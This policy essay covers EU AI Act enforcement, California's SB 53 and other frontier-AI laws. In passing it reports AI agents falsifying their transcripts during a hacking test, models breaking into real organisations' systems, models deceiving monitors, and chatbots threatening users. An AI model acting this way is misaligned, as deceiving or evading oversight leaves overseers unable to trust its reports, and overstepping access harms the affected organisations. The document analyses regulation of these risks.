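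The maker of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must manage its risks (Article 9), write technical documentation (Article 11), give customers instructions for use (Article 13) and report serious incidents (Article 73). The deployer must follow the instructions, have competent people oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the maker and the authority if it finds a risk (Article 26).

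National authorities supervise most AI systems. The AI Office supervises the models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), it also supervises systems whose maker developed the underlying model and systems built into very large online platforms. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and the national authorities. Under Article 90, the panel can formally alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, but it cannot restrict the model.

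### The Code of Practice, step by step

Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify how. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Its safety and security chapter concerns only the developers of models with systemic risk.

A developer that signs the chapter starts by writing a safety framework, which sets out how it will assess risks, when it will run tests during development, and how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It then identifies the risks of each model. It must always consider four: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights.

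The Code requires each developer to define risk tiers, in measurable terms where possible, but lets it choose the threshold for unacceptable risk. The developer analyses each risk with evaluations, published research and estimates of how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with its tiers, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before going ahead.

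Independent evaluators should also test the model for the main risks. A developer can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer has searched properly and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The developer puts all this in a Safety and Security Model Report, which the AI Office should receive before the model reaches the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The report explains why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case wanted developers to state such conditions. The developer has to update the report when something undermines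 the justification, such as the model gaining new abilities. For its most capable models, it normally has to do so at least every six months.

Serious incidents have their own reporting deadlines. According to BCLP, developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The time runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, so these deadlines would have done little to shorten the longest delays in the summer of 2026. Anthropic took up to 117 days to notify the organisations its models had broken into, but for nearly all of that time it did not know about the break-ins.

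According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. Microsoft has also signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign in July 2025.

The European Commission describes signing the Code as a way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. This is closer to the law than CSET's claim that signing gives a developer a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume it complies. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) reserve that presumption for developers that follow formal European standards. Signatories can still break the Act, though they have less paperwork and a clearer idea of what the AI Office expects. Companies that refuse to sign, such as Meta, have the same legal duties and must show in some other way that they meet them.

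### A recruitment tool built on a general-purpose model

Suppose a firm in Lyon makes a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants. It rents access to a frontier model from an American developer that has signed the Code. A German supermarket chain uses the tool to choose 50 people to interview from 2,000 applicants. Annex III of the Act lists recruitment systems as high-risk, so once those rules apply, the documents would be passed on as follows. The American developer writes the first three, and the firm in Lyon writes the rest.

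| Document | Tool's maker | Employer | National authority | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's technical documentation, with test results (Art. 53(1)(a)) | No | No | On request | On request |
| Information for firms that build on the model (Art. 53(1)(b)) | Yes | No | On request | On request |
| Model Report (the Code) | A summary, if published | A summary, if published | Not automatically | Yes |
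| Tool's technical documentation (Art. 11) | Writes it | No | On request | Not normally |
| Instructions for use (Art. 13) | Writes them | Yes | On request | Not normally |
| Serious incident report about the tool (Art. 73) | Writes it | Not automatically | Yes | Not automatically |

Annex XII lists the minimum that the developer must tell the firm in Lyon. The list includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, how much text it can take in, and the type and origin of its training data. Evaluation results are not on the list. The developer must still explain the model's limits, but it has a good deal of freedom to decide how much detail that requires.

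If the developer's tests showed that the model was worse at judging German CVs with long career breaks, the result would be in the developer's own file, but the firm in Lyon might read only that performance can vary between languages. The firm could find the problem itself by taking 1,000 German CVs, adding a two-year break to a copy of each and comparing the rankings, but only if it thought to test for career breaks.

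Article 25(4) helps somewhat by requiring the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs. But a small firm that rents a model from one of the largest AI companies is unlikely to have much say in the terms. The firm can complain to the AI Office if it suspects that the model's developer has broken its duties (Article 89(2)), and Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the channel for this. To complain about a missing test result, however, the firm needs some reason to think the result exists.

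Article 43 lets the maker of a recruitment system assess its own product and declare that it meets the Act's requirements, so nobody outside the firm has to check the tool before it goes on sale. The supermarket chain then receives instructions that should cover the tool's accuracy, its known risks and the human oversight it needs. The Act does not require a private employer to write its own safety case, as an NHS hospital in the same position would. Article 27 does require public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they use such a tool.

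Evidence also has to pass back up the supply chain. If managers at the company using the tool notice that it rejects almost everyone over 55, they must tell the firm in Lyon. If they think the tool puts people's rights at risk, they must also stop using it and inform the authority. The firm must then correct the tool. The Act does not plainly require the firm to tell the American developer, so if the model is the cause, dozens of other recruitment firms could have the same fault in their tools without knowing. An authority that investigates can ask for the model's technical documentation. If it still cannot get the information it needs, it can ask the AI Office for help under Article 75(3), as adopted in 2024. The Office then has 30 days to supply any information it considers relevant.

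The firm and the employer lose little by not seeing the Model Report, because its coverage of risks such as biological weapons would not help them assess CVs. They do need the missing evaluation results, which the developer could supply in a component safety case.

### The AI Office's powers and their first use

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It would normally begin by asking a developer for documents and information (Article 91). If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, which may include access to the source code (Article 92). It can then ask the developer to comply or to reduce the risk, and the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the EU market (Article 93). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide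 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is too late for the first requests because Borak (2026) had reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

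According to Mondaq, the Commission sent requests about copyright and transparency to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. A separate set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the companies that received this second set, but they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) linked the requests sent to more than 30 companies with the incidents of that summer, which makes the Commission's questions about safety sound broader than they probably were.

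A developer that received no request has not necessarily satisfied the Commission. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October. A request does not establish that a company has broken the law, and by early December there were no public signs that the Office had gone on to evaluate a model, order a change or fine anyone.

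The requests show that the AI Office can make developers answer questions, but not that it can judge the answers. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. It was adding 38 people when enforcement began, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7. These people have to supervise every large developer that sells in Europe, wherever it is based.

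### Later dates for high-risk systems

The firm in Lyon now has until 2 December 2027 to comply, because the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for recruitment and other Annex III systems by 16 months. The duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

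Many countries also have no authority ready to receive the evidence. mitk.am's *ԵՄ երկրները դեռևս չեն կարողանում համաձայնության գալ արհեստական բանականության հարցում* (2026) reported in November that 16 of the 27 member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming one. Ten had made a provisional choice, and six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia) had made none. An employer in one of those six countries would not know where to report a dangerous tool.

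### How a duty on one firm changes what another spends

Model developers and application makers both affect how safe the final product is, and each has a reason to leave the expensive work to the other. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this as a game. A regulator sets minimum levels of safety, the developer brings the model up to some level of safety, and the application maker then raises that level further. The developer and the application maker share the revenue, which grows with the product's safety.

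In a simple version of their model, revenue equals the final level of safety. The developer pays the square of the level it reaches, and the maker pays the square of what it adds. If they split the revenue equally, their formulas give these results:

| Rule | Level the developer reaches | Final safety | Developer's profit | Maker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
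| Final product at least 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Final product at least 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Model at least 0.5, final product at least 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Surprisingly, the product in the second row becomes less safe after the regulator steps in. Without a rule, if the developer did nothing, the maker would stop at 0.25 and the developer's half of the revenue would be only 0.125, so the developer does its share. Once the law obliges the maker to reach 0.4, the developer can do nothing and still collect half of 0.4, or 0.2. The maker spends more than before, but not enough to make up for what the developer no longer contributes.

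A strict rule on the maker alone doesn't have this effect, because the product must reach the required level. But the developer then does just enough to keep the maker in the market, and the maker earns nothing. The developer and the maker are both better off with rules for both than with no rule. Each is willing to do more work if the other does too, but neither can trust the other's promise unless the law enforces it.

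The result depends on the assumption that safer products earn more. If employers could not tell a fair recruitment tool from an unfair one, the developer might never have invested in fairness and so would have no investment to withdraw. One of the researchers wrote in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East) that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

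*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches a different result with another economic model. In that model, a weak rule for the firms that build on a developer's AI model changes nothing, and a stricter one never reduces the developer's investment. If the law instead makes the developer do more, the other firms do less, and a very strict rule could drive the developer out of the market. Because the economic models disagree, we cannot tell from theory whether rules for the firms that build on AI models will cause developers to cut back, and there will be no European data until the high-risk rules have applied for some time.

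The Act puts duties on both layers, as Laufer and colleagues recommend, but those duties do not always concern the same harm. If the firm in Lyon used a smaller model without systemic risk, the Act would require the developer to give the firm documents but not to make the model safer. If the firm used a frontier model, the developer's safety duties would mainly concern disasters. In both cases, the legal duty to make the tool accurate and fair to applicants would fall almost entirely on the firm, which is close to the arrangement that can backfire. Laufer and colleagues find this effect only where the law requires less than the firms would have done anyway, so whether it occurs would depend on how strict the rules turn out to be.

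### What the AI Office cannot see in a test result

A complete set of documents may still omit what a regulator most needs to know. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that many of developers' decisions look technical but rest on judgements about what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing. The Code specifies when a developer must disclose something, but largely lets the developer decide what is relevant and how to describe it.

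One of her examples comes from OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-6 Astra. In tests of dangerous abilities, OpenAI counted the model's refusals as successes, assuming it could have done the tasks but would not. This assumption is cautious because it overstates the danger if it is wrong. Another developer could count refusals as failures and report a much lower score for an identical model. Martino Lena also points out that OpenAI released Astra although the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and that better science could not have settled whether this was acceptable.

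The decision to stop testing is even easier to miss. Suppose two developers each report that outside testers found no universal jailbreak. One stopped after 200 hours because the launch date had arrived, and the other after 2,000. If testers would find such a jailbreak once in every 500 hours on average, the first developer had a 67% chance of finding nothing and the second about 2%. The first developer's result is therefore very weak evidence that the model has no such jailbreak, and the second's is much stronger, even though the two reports state the same finding.

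Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where developers have to make such judgements. At each point, a developer would state what it decided and on what principle. The Office could then compare companies and question those that often differ from the rest. She would not have the Office tell developers what to decide, because she thinks the technology moves too fast for fixed standards.

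The criticism is somewhat too strong, since both of her OpenAI examples come from a document the company published. Developers must also explain in the Model Report why they accept the remaining risk, as she partly acknowledges. Her better point is that the companies' explanations are hard to compare because each company uses its own terms. A common list would help, and it would take little extra work because developers have already made the decisions.

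Companies could also treat the taxonomy as a formality. A company might write that it stopped testing "when further testing yielded diminishing returns" and satisfy the taxonomy without revealing anything. The Office could demand numbers, such as hours of testing and the date of the last new finding. But if 200 hours seemed too few, the Office would still need a standard to justify objecting, and the taxonomy deliberately does not provide one.

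### Hungary's proposal for EU teams inside laboratories

In October 2026, Hungary circulated an informal paper that proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team of European experts. The experts would join developers during development and testing, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop work on a model, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). The paper also asked for a network of national contact points in case a developer loses control of a model, and for evaluators who have passed security checks in advance, as Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reported. Developers would have to accept the evaluators, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*.

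The plan goes well beyond the AI Office's current powers. According to Mondaq, the Office can inspect premises and interview staff when it investigates an AI system it supervises, but it investigates models through evaluations and requests for information. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's technology minister, argues that developers' voluntary commitments are not enough. The summer's incidents partly support him, because an outsider with the power to stop work might have paused OpenAI's tests on 27 June, when the company's staff let them continue.

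Martino Lena doubts that access is sufficient, since extra experts would still judge a model by the developer's standards. This objection is fair for evaluators who only run tests, but it applies less to a team that can stop a project, which must form its own view of what is acceptable. The team would also see developers' decisions as they were made, including those that are never reported, and could use the taxonomy to identify which decisions to look for.

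Finding enough experts would be difficult. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI. If the EU placed that many with each of five developers, it would need 30, and the AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 staff before its latest expansion. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the leading companies can earn more than $1 million. Experts who work beside a developer's staff for months may also come to share their assumptions or hope for a job there. Boeing's case shows how much can go wrong when the people who check a product depend on the company that makes it, although EU experts would not be on the developer's payroll.

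The EU also has little power over a training run in California. It can bar a finished model from its market, and a developer that valued European customers might admit the team to avoid that. Another might instead release its model in Europe late or not at all. Europeans would still face some of the risk, since an agent that escapes from an American laboratory can attack a company in Europe even if the model is not on sale there. This is partly why Tanács also wants an international agreement. Finland and Estonia have asked for something less ambitious, an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. The AI Office could begin to build that under Article 92 without a new law, if it can hire the evaluators.

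## California's SB 53 as a source of evidence

California rejected a strict AI law and chose to collect evidence first, whereas the EU gave its AI Office the power to take a model off the market. The rejected bill, Senate Bill (SB) 1047, had passed the state legislature in 2024. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it would have required developers of the largest models to follow safety procedures before training, undergo outside audits every year and report incidents within 72 hours. Developers would also have needed the ability to shut a model down completely, which critics thought technically infeasible, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

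Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, saying that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish or report what they know.

### Should regulators wait for strong evidence?

The veto was part of a wider argument about the evidence dilemma. If a government acts early, it may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. This choice is especially hard with AI because models change faster than researchers can study them.

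Supporters of "evidence-based AI policy" generally don't want governments to adopt costly or lasting rules without strong evidence of a risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several of them. Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues told Governor Newsom in an open letter that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of disaster from human-level AI, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted new rules only once people understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems.

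This is a good argument against hasty restrictions. A risk estimate for a frontier model would rest on even weaker assumptions than the FAA's estimate for the 737 MAX, and a ban based on it could deprive people of a useful system for no benefit. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence only in cases like this, when policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". They also called for incident reporting and a registry, but did not specify what regulators should do about either.

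Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard of evidence makes the evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Some harms are also hard to measure, and there is no data on an unprecedented accident until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth.

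They add that industries have often called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". A 1990 paper against climate action called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, had helped the company deny the dangers of smoking. He later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

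The evidence against tobacco was already strong by 1965, because the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. The tobacco example therefore shows that people can demand evidence in bad faith, but not that a government should act when evidence is weak. Climate change is a closer match, because much was still uncertain in the 1980s. But Casper and colleagues chose both cases knowing that the danger was real. A fair test would include technologies that people feared and that turned out to be harmless.

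They also point out that five members of Bommasani's group, including a vice president at Meta, had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Readers should know this, but it does not make the group's argument wrong.

### Rules that produce evidence

In their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they go about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. They argue that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce evidence.

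A reporting duty can be worth its cost even when a restriction is not. The regulator in the earlier example counted 20 billion of harm and could restrict the system at a cost of 50 million, so its threshold was 0.25%. If it now puts the probability of harm at only 0.1%, its expected loss is 20 million, and a restriction is not worth the cost. But suppose a reporting duty would cost 1 million, have a 50% chance of revealing the danger if it exists, and never raise a false alarm. The regulator would then have a 0.05% chance of learning that it should spend 50 million to avoid a loss of 20 billion, which is worth about 10 million on average. The duty is worth nothing, however, if nobody who receives the reports can act on them.

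Casper and colleagues propose 15 process goals, nine of which only require developers to document something. They argue that documents change behaviour if courts and the public can read them, because a company that has recorded a danger will find it hard to justify ignoring it. Without a duty to document, companies have a reason to write less down, and lawyers often advise them to.

They consider the cost of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" but do not measure it, and it would matter more to a small company than to a large one. They also respond to the worry that reporting duties will lead to stricter rules later. They say that if this happens, it will be because the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

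In practice the two camps could support much the same law. After his veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Under its principle of "trust but verify", companies would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies would check their claims. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then expanded SB 53 to follow the report (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

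### Who must report what, and to whom

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. This threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Hospitals, employers and other deployers have no duties under the law unless they also train such models.

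The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The law therefore does not cover a biased recruitment tool, however many people it harms.

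| Evidence | Who provides it | Who receives it | What the state may do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, reviewed every year | Large developers | The public | Seek a penalty if the developer breaks its own framework |
| Transparency report for each new model | All frontier developers, but only large ones must summarise risk assessments | The public | Seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish it or misleads |
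| Summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large developers | The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), in confidence | Read it, with access only for staff who need it |
| Report of a critical safety incident, within 15 days of discovery | All frontier developers | Cal OES, in confidence | Review it, and pass it to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government |
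| Warning from an employee | Staff who work on the risk of such incidents | The attorney general, a federal authority or someone senior in the company | The attorney general may pass it on in the same way |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the developer sets its risk thresholds, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. The law doesn't prescribe the thresholds, but it requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. If OpenAI put its 30-minute rule for serious alerts into its framework, California could penalise the company for ignoring it. But OpenAI could change the framework, as long as it published the new version with a justification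 within 30 days. A vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one, and most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored were vague.

The summaries of risk from internal use could be the most valuable item, because they may concern models the public has never seen. However, the law requires a summary of "any assessment" of this risk, so a developer that does few assessments will have little to report. The law lets Cal OES share incident reports and employees' warnings with other parts of government, but it has no similar provision for these summaries, so the officials best able to understand them might never see them.

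Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years, but they do not have to send it to the state.

Late amendments also reduced the number of people who qualify for SB 53's employee protections, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer outside the safety team who discovers a danger does not get the new protection. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation, but a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken the law.

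Measured against the 15 goals, SB 53 achieves about half, at least in part.

| Goal of Casper and colleagues | Does SB 53 meet it? |
|---|---|
| Set up a public AI institute | No |
| Register models with the government | No |
| Document intended uses and basic facts | Partly, because developers need not disclose a model's scale |
| Report internal risk assessments | Yes, in summary |
| Require independent risk assessments | Partly, because developers need only disclose how far they used outsiders |
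| Report plans to reduce risk | Yes |
| Report on uses and effects after release | No, apart from incidents |
| Document security measures | Yes |
| Document computing resources | No |
| Document shutdown procedures | No |
| Give the public redacted documents and the authorities full ones | Partly, because the authorities do not automatically get the full ones |
| Let courts compare developers' documents | No |
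| Label AI-generated content | No |
| Protect and reward whistleblowers | Partly, because it offers no reward |
| Report incidents | Yes |

### Can anyone block a release?

SB 53 does not let any public body block, delay or withdraw a model. A developer must publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the model's release, so officials may first read it on release day. A court can issue an injunction under the law only to protect an employee from retaliation. SB 53 leaves other laws in place, and one of them might let a court stop a release in a particular case.

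The main sanction is a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek it, and only from a large developer. Smaller frontier developers have reporting duties but face no such penalty for ignoring them. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion of revenue would be $600 million. A $1 million penalty is unlikely to change such a company's decision about a launch, although a public finding that it had broken its own safety framework might.

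The value of SB 53's evidence therefore depends on people whose powers come from other sources. Cal OES could forward an incident report to the federal government, which might restrict the model under export law, as it did with Fable 5. Customers could read a transparency report and decide not to buy. Legislators could use several years of reports to write a stricter law, which is the use the working group had most clearly in mind.

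### What counts as an incident

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The break-ins of summer 2026 caused no reported injuries, so any duty to report them would have come from the fourth category. OpenAI's case arguably qualifies, because some of its agents falsified their transcripts during a hacking test that was not designed to provoke deception. The three incidents Anthropic found seem to fall outside it, because the models had been told that the real systems were part of a simulation. A state office could therefore learn of some of the year's most informative incidents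 from the news.

The 15 days also start at discovery, a term the law does not define. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies to write their own definition. A company might count from the first alert, or from the day its investigators understood what had happened, which can be weeks later.

### The first year

Cal OES had not yet released its official reporting system when Mondaq's advice appeared, and gave companies contact details to use in the meantime. It now has a portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. In February 2026, Wiener thought it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

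No official count of developers' filings exists yet. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' warnings are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot request them. Cal OES and the attorney general must each publish reports of anonymised totals, starting on 1 January 2027. The law covers so few companies that officials may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep them anonymous.

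The most substantial study so far came out in November 2026. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, wrote it for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, mainly as a guide for officials who implement laws of this kind. They call SB 53 "a critical first step" and list three choices that California still has to get right:

- Which companies should the law cover? The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. A threshold based on computing power may miss a dangerous model that a developer trained more efficiently.
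- How detailed should frameworks be? If a framework is too general, nobody can tell whether the company has broken it.
- How should officials sort incident reports? Cal OES has to recognise which of them needs an expert's attention, and quickly enough to matter.

The study also identifies three areas where California needs better evidence or more capacity to judge it. Too few people and organisations can evaluate models and check developers' claims. Government may not receive enough information about serious incidents. The state will also need a way to deal with AI systems that fully automate AI research, which could make models improve very fast. Much of that research would happen inside companies, so the internal-use summaries would be the state's best source on it.

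Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This objection is largely right. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it gives officials no power to enter their premises or rerun their tests. California has since adopted standards for independent AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

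Three contributors to the Carnegie study have moved to organisations with a stake in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote it, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another co-writer, has joined Cal OES, which receives the reports. The study discloses all three moves and states that the contributors did their work on it before moving. Readers might still be more cautious about its advice on how much detail to demand from companies, though nothing suggests that the moves influenced it. Chen's move may help the state, since Cal OES needs people who can understand what developers send.

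### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point". Illinois also requires outside audits.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is stricter than SB 53 in some respects. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services would oversee them, and repeated violations could bring a penalty of up to $3 million.

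A developer that operates in all three states can probably publish one framework for all of them, if it meets every requirement of each law. Incident reports are harder to combine. Suppose a company establishes on a Monday morning that its model has deceived its monitors in a way that both New York and California cover. The company must report to New York by Thursday morning, but it has until the Tuesday 15 days later to report to California. New York's officials could know about the incident for twelve days before California's do, even if the company is based in San Francisco.

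SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own incident reporting, but it has no such provision for another state's rule. It also does not require Cal OES to share what it learns with New York or Illinois. The developer would have to file separately with each state, and the accounts might differ because the company knew more by the later deadline. A company might instead send every state the same report at the earliest deadline, which would give California faster notice than its own law requires.

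If New York's 72-hour rule produced useful warnings, California could adopt it. But because the reports are confidential, one state cannot easily find out what another has received unless they agree to share them.

A federal law could replace all three, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to discourage state regulation of AI, but an executive order does not normally override a state law by itself, so the main threat would come from Congress.

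### Who supplies evidence to federal agencies

Federal agencies already collect evidence about AI by inviting the public to comment on proposed rules and requests for information. Responses are voluntary. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a University of Washington preprint, examined what people choose to submit.

They found 40 such consultations at ten agencies, all strongly related to AI and all followed by some government response, such as guidance or a report. These had drawn 13,698 comments. After removing duplicates and comments shorter than two pages, the researchers had 2,664 left. They used a language model to extract the citations. It found between 81% and 90% of the citations in comments that people had marked by hand, depending on the citations' form.

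Businesses cited less in their comments than any other kind of organisation did. The table compares each group with businesses, for comments of the same length.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 |
| Universities | 2.4 times as many | About 8 times |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Trade associations | 1.7 times | About the same |
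| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did, so companies may leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them. About 42% of citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, and this share did not differ reliably between groups. Just over half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of the 779 accounted for 55% of these self-citations. The 38 included companies, universities and civil society groups.

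Tran and colleagues conclude that companies are not using public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical information. They add that businesses cite little evidence, which conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. The data do not fully support that second conclusion, because the business group includes many kinds of company, and those that cite little may not be the ones that called for evidence-based policy. The study also cannot show whether any of the evidence affected a rule.

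The number of citations is also a poor measure of their quality. A civil society group can cite forty sources that all support its position, so the paper needs better evidence than the number and variety of such groups' sources to describe them as "honest brokers", who keep a range of options open.

The count would also miss much of what developers know. A company could describe an unpublished test of its own model in two paragraphs without citing anything, and regulators might learn more from that than from a dozen articles. The count also excluded supplementary attachments, where a company might put its data. Companies can choose not to mention such a test in a public consultation, but SB 53 requires large developers to at least summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and the results, when they release a new model.

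## Proposals for who should have the final say

California's SB 53 lets officials read about a dangerous model but gives none of them the power to hold it back. By December 2026 there were four main proposals for who should have that power, or something close to it. A committee of British MPs wants a public regulator. California and Illinois have turned to private auditors. The largest American developers have offered to let outsiders watch but would keep the decision. Some people who build AI controls for businesses think the organisation that uses a system should decide what it does.

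### A regulator that can say no

*Guardrails for growth* (2026) makes the fullest case for giving a public authority the final say. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group, published it on 18 November. In October, the committee heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic describe the safety concerns that led them to leave. It then put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

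The developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But companies use different safety thresholds, and each judges whether its own models meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. AISI can test a model only if the developer agrees. If AISI thought a model was too dangerous and the developer disagreed, the developer could still release it.

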